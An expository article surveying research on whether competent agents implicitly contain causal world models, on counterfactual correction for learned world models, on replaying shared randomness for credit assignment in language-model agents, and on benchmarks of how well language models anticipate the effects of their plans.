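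The observer announces a lottery. With probability q, someone will set X to 1 and leave Y alone. Otherwise, someone will set Y to 0. If q is 0, the agent should bet on 0, and if q is 1, it should bet on 1 in either model. In between, the probability that Y is 1 equals q × P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)), so the best bet changes when this product reaches one third. The observer raises q until the agent switches, then calculates

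P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1 / (3q)

The agent switches at 42 per cent in model A, which gives 0.8, and at 67 per cent in model B, which gives 0.5. The observer sees only the bets, never X or Y.

A similar lottery gives the answer for do(X = 0), which is 0.2 in model A and 0.5 in model B. Setting X therefore changes Y in model A but not in model B, so only model A has an arrow from X to Y.

For larger systems, the observer starts with the variables that directly affect the payoff and works backwards through their causes. To study one variable, the observer uses shifts that fix the variables outside the path from it to the payoff. If changing one of the fixed variables changes the recovered probabilities, there is an arrow from that variable to the one under study.

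### How accurate is the recovered model?

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. If its regret in the betting example can be as high as 0.1 points, it might switch anywhere between 37.5 and 45.8 per cent in model A, and the observer's estimate of 0.8 could instead fall anywhere between 0.73 and 0.89. Halving the regret roughly halves the error. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error in each probability grows at most in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. The observer may miss weak causal relations but can avoid reporting false ones by drawing an arrow only when the possible errors are too small to explain the evidence for it.

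Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 simulated environments, each with two possible decisions and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. When the permitted regret was 30 per cent of the difference in average payoff between the two decisions, the observer still identified the cause in about 90 per cent of the environments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They calculated the agent's choices from the true model and then made them worse, so the simulation tests the observer's method, not whether training produces such agents.

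They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

*Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) later relaxed one of the assumptions, extending the theorem to agents whose actions change their environment, such as a factory robot that moves around and transforms products.

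It is harder to accept the assumption that the agent learns of each shift from outside the modelled world. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that real agents have to notice changes through their own senses. Richens and Everitt argue that announced shifts are easier to handle, so any knowledge needed to handle them is also needed for unannounced ones. This is correct, but because unannounced shifts are harder, fewer real agents will achieve the low regret that the theorem assumes.

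### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem about agents that pursue new goals in an environment whose rules stay the same. A world model is a learned predictor of how an environment changes, usually given the agent's action. Here it consists of transition probabilities, which specify how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current state and can eventually reach any state from any other.

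In this theorem, a goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. For every goal up to some depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

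To find a transition probability, the observer sets either-or goals. Suppose a button opens a door 30 per cent of the time and the door then closes again. The agent can achieve its goal in two ways:

- raise its left arm, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most k times
- raise its right arm, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than k times

The agent's first move shows which result it is pursuing. In ten presses, the door has a 38 per cent chance of opening at most twice and a 65 per cent chance of opening at most three times, so the best possible agent switches from right to left when k reaches 3. The observer subtracts a half from 3 and divides by the number of presses, which gives an estimate of 0.25. With 100 presses, the agent switches when k reaches 30, and the estimate is 0.295.

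If p is the true probability and n is the greatest depth at which the agent meets the standard, Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Testing 100 presses takes a goal of depth 201. For the door, the bound is then 0.046 if the agent is as good as possible. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one has the same bound at depth 2,001. So even a fairly unreliable agent's choices must reflect accurate probabilities if it maintains a given fraction of the best possible success rate on long enough goals.

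*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes choose at random. The extension requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin to choose its first move could achieve half the best success rate without revealing anything. Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that do not choose at random. For example, if the best possible agent would rather try for three failures in a row than one success, but would rather try for one success than four failures in a row, the probability of success must be between 0.276 and 0.318.

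### Why short-sighted agents escape

An agent whose goal depends only on the next state does not need to represent these probabilities. Suppose one button opens a door 80 per cent of the time and another opens it 30 per cent of the time. To have the best chance of opening the door on the next step, the agent only has to rank the first button above the second. It would make the same choice if the figures were 8 and 3 per cent.

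Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of such an agent may not constrain the transition probabilities at all. If all actions were equally good, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. Goals with several steps reveal more because they can make the agent compare the chances of different results, such as three openings and four.

The agent in the betting example also makes only one decision, but an observer can still infer the unknown probability from its choices. The agent has to respond correctly to lotteries with known odds, so the observer can compare the unknown probability with those odds.

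### Testing the extraction method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount of training. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities for some of these agents.

| Depth setting used by the observer | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
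|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply, but the method still worked when the agents did well on average. Increasing the depth beyond 50 helped little. After 10,000 steps, an agent had tried each action in each state about 100 times on average, and frequencies estimated from 100 trials are typically off by about 0.03. Most of the remaining error therefore probably came from the agent rather than the method.

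These agents had built explicit world models and used them to plan. The observer had no access to those models, so the test shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour alone. It does not show that agents trained without an explicit model acquire one.

### What it means to contain a model

In both theorems, an agent "contains" a model if someone who knew all its choices could calculate the model from them. The agent need not store the model in a readable form or use it to plan. Richens and colleagues state this limit, and the Alignment Forum post calls the term "world model" misleading because of it. The post compares the theorem about shifts to a well-known result in decision theory. If a person's bets follow certain rules, an observer can work out a utility function from them, even if the person never calculates utilities.

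A table of instructions would qualify. Suppose someone who knew model A listed the best bet for every lottery, in steps of one percentage point. The entries for the lottery above would change from 0 to 1 between 41 and 42 per cent, so an observer could infer that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is between 0.79 and 0.81. The table contains this information, but it has no diagram and performs no calculation.

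Cifuentes gives a stranger case, in which all states look the same to the agent. The theorem still holds because the goals refer to the real states. The agent needs to know the transition probability only to choose its first move. After that, it can do as well as possible by acting at random, and it may achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred instead to the agent's observations, the agent could perform perfectly without knowing the underlying world.

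Recovering a complete model requires knowing the agent's choices under a very wide range of shifts or goals, but an observer of a real system will usually see far fewer. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on what an agent will do in a new environment, given its past behaviour. They assume that a world model guides the agent, which neither theorem establishes.

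### Where does the causal information come from?

Both theorems assume a competent agent and establish what else must be true of it. They don't guarantee that training will produce such an agent. The theorem about shifts therefore doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem, which is about what observational data can determine.

An agent trained only on the records of models A and B would have to bet the same way in both. Suppose the lottery sets X to 1 with a probability of 51 per cent. The agent's regret would then be about 0.23 points on average if it bet on 1 and model B were true, or if it bet on 0 and model A were true. (Betting at random could halve the larger regret but not remove it.) An agent with a lower regret than this in whichever model was true would have to bet on 1 in model A and on 0 in model B. Its bet would therefore reveal which model was true, and it could not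 have learned which bet to make from the records.

The missing information might come from experiments, from a correct assumption built into the agent, or from data collected after a shift. Richens and Everitt discuss a system that predicts a label, such as a disease, from features that the label causes, such as symptoms. Ordinary records of both do not in general show which is the cause. But if a shift in the label changes the distribution of the features, unlabelled examples from the new environment can in principle reveal the causal direction. Without a source of this kind, no training method can guarantee low regret across all shifts.

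The theorem also shows that good choices for a single payoff rule are enough to answer every interventional question about the variables that influence the payoff, including questions about the effects of variables that neither the agent nor the observer can see. An agent that can handle fewer shifts may have learned only part of the model.

### What perfect behaviour leaves open

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose pressing a button produces new values of X and Y, and each pair occurs as often as in the table for models A and B. An agent that knows these frequencies can plan perfectly for any goal, because it knows the effects of its own action. It does not need to know whether X affects Y unless someone else starts setting X.

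An agent that adapts perfectly to every shift may still be unable to answer counterfactual questions about a particular case. Suppose it decides who gets the drug in the half-and-half trial, and its payoff depends on how many patients recover. In one world the drug affects nobody, and in the other it reverses every patient's outcome. Every shift has the same effect on the average payoff in both worlds, so the same policy is best in both. The agent can therefore choose the best policy without determining whether a treated patient who recovered would have recovered without the drug, and an observer could not work out the answer from its choices.

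## Can a system tell what a different action would have done?

Suppose a boat heads north and an unseen current pushes it off course. Before the trip, its controller could predict only where each heading would lead on average across the currents it might meet. This foresight belongs to the interventional level. After the trip, one can also ask where the boat would have ended up if it had headed east in the same current. This hindsight is counterfactual because it concerns a disturbance that has already occurred.

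Hindsight helps separate a bad decision from bad luck. Suppose action A succeeds 60 per cent of the time and action B 50 per cent. A system that chose A and failed still made the better choice given what it knew. But B might have worked in all of A's failures or in none of them, so the success rates are not enough to determine whether B would have worked in this case.

The same problem arises in training. A system that learns from rewards has to work out which of its actions caused them, and a good action followed by bad luck looks like a bad one.

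### Why a perfect world model is not enough

Engineers usually train a world model on factual transitions, which are records of a situation, the action taken and what happened next. No such record contains the outcomes of two actions under the same disturbance. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that even a model that predicts these transitions perfectly cannot, on its own, determine what a different action would have done, for the same reason that no experiment could distinguish U from 1 − U.

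This limit remains even when we run a world model backwards to recover the noise behind an outcome. The same noise may have a different effect under another action, as in the earlier example where the noise changes sign.

### Carrying over the surprise

The paper's solution is to take the observed outcome and add the difference between the world model's predictions for the two actions:

estimated outcome under a′ = observed outcome + μ(a′) − μ(a)

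Here a is the action taken, a′ is the alternative, and μ is the world model's prediction, averaged over possible disturbances. Suppose the model predicts that heading north will take the boat 10 metres north, and heading east will take it 10 metres east. The boat heads north and ends up 10 metres north and 3 metres east of where it started. The current must have pushed it 3 metres further east than average, so heading east would have taken it 13 metres east.

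This is exact if the current pushes the boat by the same amount on either heading, which is the additive-noise assumption. Control engineers have long reused prediction errors in a similar way. The new work shows when reusing them is justified for networks that learn from images. The method needs no counterfactual data or retraining.

Most currents vary from place to place, so the boat's heading affects which current it meets. Over a short time this matters little, provided the motor and the current act as separate forces, because the motor can then change the current's effect only by moving the boat to where the current is different.

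For example, suppose a boat can move forward at 1 or 3 metres per second. A current pushes it forward or backward at 1 metre per second, with equal chance, and grows 10 per cent stronger with each metre the boat advances. After one second, the current has moved the boat by about a metre, and the estimate of where the other speed would have taken it is wrong by about 10 centimetres. Halving the time to half a second halves the current's effect to about 50 centimetres but cuts the error to a quarter, about 2.5 centimetres.

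In general, for a transition of duration h, the paper proves that the root-mean-square error is at most

2Ch²

where C limits the size of all effects beyond the first-order ones, including the interaction between action and disturbance. As a share of the variance that the disturbance causes, the squared error therefore shrinks in proportion to h². The paper also proves that no method using only factual transitions and one observed outcome can improve on this rate in the worst case. However, the bound does not show how short a transition has to be for a particular system, because factual records do not reveal C.

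### How accurate is the correction?

The researchers tested the correction on simulators, which can replay the same disturbance with a different action and show what would have happened. The four main simulators modelled a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching robot arm and the transport of liquid. The disturbances included faults such as an offset in a motor's target position. Existing image networks turned each frame into a list of features, and a predictor trained on 8,000 recorded episodes per simulator learned how actions changed those features.

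The researchers also tested hindsight planning, in which a planner had to choose, after one attempt, the command that would have reached a given goal under the same disturbance. These tests included a fifth simulator, of an underwater vehicle.

| Method | Variance in the true counterfactual outcomes explained | Goals reached in hindsight planning |
|---|---|---|
| World model alone | 38–46% | 9–25% |
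| Exact simulator, averaging over disturbances | 49–51% | 14–23% |
| World model with the correction | 86–96% | 35–69% |

The corrected model did better than the exact simulator because it used the observed outcome, which carried information about the disturbance. When the researchers substituted an outcome from a different disturbance, the explained variance fell to between −15 and 6 per cent. (A negative figure means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average.) The correction needed more data for the underwater vehicle, where it explained 71 to 74 per cent of the variance with the standard 8,000 episodes and 90 to 94 per cent with sixteen times as many.

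A surprise helps later decisions only if its cause persists. In three-step tasks, the correction raised success from 4–25 per cent to 11–51 per cent when one fault lasted throughout. It made little consistent difference when a new disturbance occurred at each step. With no disturbance, it lowered success by 4 to 15 percentage points, presumably because the "surprise" then consisted only of the model's own errors.

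### Worn motors and collisions

The correction fails when a disturbance scales the command instead of adding its own force. Suppose a worn motor delivers 80 per cent of the commanded movement, while the average motor delivers all of it. A command to move 10 centimetres moves the arm 8. For a command of 20, the correction predicts 8 + 20 − 10, or 18 centimetres, but the arm would actually move 16. Shorter transitions do not help, because the error shrinks no faster than the effect of the wear. On the simulated hand with a fault of this kind, the correction explained at most 11 per cent of the variance, compared with 41 to 42 per cent for the world model alone.

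Collisions cause a different problem, because a slight disturbance can determine whether a robot touches an object at all. In a block-pushing simulator, the researchers applied the correction with exact average predictions, which ruled out learning errors. The corrected predictions explained 6, −16 and −44 per cent of the variance in the block's three velocities. Predictions that ignored the observed outcome would have explained 20 to 39 per cent.

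The choice of measurements also matters. Positions can be meaningfully added and subtracted, but doing the same with pictures of a boat leaves a dark imprint and a blurred copy. The correction worked best when the researchers first converted the image features into physical quantities such as joint angles, a step that required some labelled frames.

The records must also be free of hidden confounding, such as that caused by a skipper who felt the current and steered against it.

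Some of these failures are visible in factual records. If a motor's wear varies, for instance, its outcomes spread more widely under larger commands. But equal spreads would not confirm that the noise is additive, so they do not show that the correction is safe. An engineer needs to know how the disturbance enters the system, or to test two actions under the same disturbance.

### Replaying the same luck

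Software agents can sometimes test exactly what a different action would have done. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words, and these are the only source of randomness if its search engine and the program that grades its answers are deterministic. In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) trained search agents by changing one decision in an episode, such as a search query, and rerunning the rest with the same random numbers.

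Suppose one query leads to a correct answer 55 per cent of the time and another 45 per cent. If each run uses fresh random numbers, the two results will differ about half the time, and in 40 per cent of those cases the worse query will be the one that leads to the correct answer. With shared random numbers, the results might ideally differ only 10 per cent of the time, with the better query always leading to the correct answer in those cases. In the experiments, sharing the numbers reduced the proportion of decisions given credit of the wrong sign from 21.7 to 6.9 per cent.

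This also improved the trained agents. On seven sets of questions, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 42.7 per cent correct, compared with 40.3 per cent under a method that reran episodes with fresh random numbers and generated about as much text. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 46.5 and 44.3 per cent.

The answer from a single replay still depends partly on how the software turns random numbers into words. Another procedure with the same word probabilities could pair the outcomes differently. But Surio and colleagues prove that the average credit does not depend on the pairing, so training can rely on that average.

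Some methods avoid the computation needed to rerun episodes by having a language model assess the actions afterward. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the model receives the outcome and estimates which actions led to it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of such methods, cautions that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from causal contribution. For example, an agent's success in guessing a password does not make guessing a good strategy.

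In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) instead give a set of possible outcomes that could have followed if a user had phrased a request to an agent differently. They calibrate their method in advance so that the set contains the true outcome with high probability. They tested it on the control of a wireless network.

### Futures that look alike

Predicting the effects of future actions has its own problems, even though experiments can in principle test the predictions. In a maze with identical corridors, turning left or right may produce almost the same picture but lead to different places. A world model trained to predict pictures can therefore be accurate while barely distinguishing the two actions. Zhou and Zhang (2026) call this "counterfactual collapse" in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability*,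 although it is interventional in Pearl's terms because it concerns the effects of future actions.

The test compares the model's internal representations of the futures it predicts for different action sequences. The score is the probability that the representations for two sequences with different outcomes are further apart than those for two sequences with the same outcome. A score of 0.5 means the representations do not separate the outcomes, and 1 means they separate them perfectly.

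Five standard types of world model scored between 0.58 and 0.71 on the maze and on a task of pushing a partly hidden object. Across the five, this score's correlation with planning success was 0.95 in the maze and 0.94 on the pushing task. Five models is a very small sample, though, and models that are better overall might do better on both measures.

Zhou and Zhang then trained a model to separate futures with different outcomes, especially those that looked alike. Its scores rose to 0.84 and 0.86. It succeeded in 79 per cent of mazes, compared with 67 per cent for the best of the other models, and in 75 per cent of pushing tasks, compared with 65 per cent. Leaving out the look-alike examples removed most of the gain. However, the training used the simulator's hidden state for information about outcomes, which the other models did not receive. Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that they have not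 separated the benefit of this information from that of their training method.

### Language models that plan ahead

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested how well language models anticipate the effects of a whole plan. They built a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects and gave six models 100 cooking tasks. Some errors stop a plan immediately, such as trying to pick up an egg with full hands. Other errors are latent. A robot that cuts raw chicken and then salad on the same unwashed board can finish every step, but the salad is contaminated.

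The researchers also tried prompting the model to predict how each action would change the kitchen, check for problems and revise the action if necessary. The table gives the percentage of plans of each kind.

| Model | Free of errors | Free of errors, predicting first | With latent failures | With latent failures, predicting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 54 | 56 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17 | 24 | 32 | 24 |
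| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 | 52 | 29 | 20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1 | 26 | 48 | 35 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 1 | 1 | 46 | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 52 | 43 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 had evidently learned much more about the consequences of actions than their first plans suggested. When GPT-5.4 predicted the next state of the kitchen without checking for hazards, it made 61 per cent fewer immediate errors but no fewer latent ones. Checking for hazards without tracking the state halved the latent errors.

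An accurate simulator does not ensure that a model will plan well either. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested nine GPT, Llama and Qwen models that can process images. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake, navigating, moving objects with a robot arm and solving box-pushing puzzles. Before acting, a model could try an action in an exact copy of the environment, so simulator errors could not explain any failure to benefit.

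Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one and rose by one or two percentage points for two. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21 per cent of episodes, and its success rate rose from 47 to 48 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every episode, and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 per cent. Requiring the models to simulate first made the average results even worse.

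In many failures, the models planned the same thing repeatedly or misread the simulation. They also tended to test a single guess instead of comparing several actions. Episodes with more simulator calls were less successful, though harder episodes may have prompted more calls. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

Training may help more than access to a simulator. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes language models trained to predict the result of each action in more than 10 million records of agents using search engines, terminals, phones and other software. This training improved the models' later performance as agents on seven benchmarks. But according to *Internalizing the Future* (2026), agents trained only on the format of looking ahead learn to imitate foresight without predicting reliably.

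### What can a system check by acting?

A system can check its predictions about an action by taking that action repeatedly. If a world model predicts that a boat on a given heading has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the harbour, a hundred trips on that heading will show whether the prediction is roughly right, as long as no hidden confounder affects both the choice of heading and the result.

This works only if someone measures the relevant outcome. In another test in the simulated kitchen, GPT-5.4 received an update after every step. Its immediate errors fell from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan, but its latent errors rose from 1.11 to 1.98. The updates gave no warning of latent failures, and Lu and colleagues suggest that the extra steps GPT-5.4 took to fix other problems created more opportunities for such failures. A laboratory test could detect the contaminated salad, but only after the contamination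 had become irreversible.

A system can check its estimate of what a different action would have done only if the same disturbance occurs again. The boat can return to its starting point and head east while the current lasts, and a software agent can run again with the same random numbers. Enough of these paired trials would show how much the effect of changing the action depends on the disturbance, and therefore whether the correction is safe to use in similar events that nobody can repeat.

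Once the exact conditions of an event have passed, no later observation can directly check a claim about what a different action would have done. Suppose a delivery robot brakes on ice, hits a wall and reports that steering would have avoided the collision. Engineers can measure how often steering works on ice, which may put bounds on the probability that it would have worked this time. But two models of the robot can make the same predictions for every future trial and still give different answers about this collision. If developers reward the robot for explanations they find convincing, they cannot use the outcome of the event to tell whether those explanations are true.
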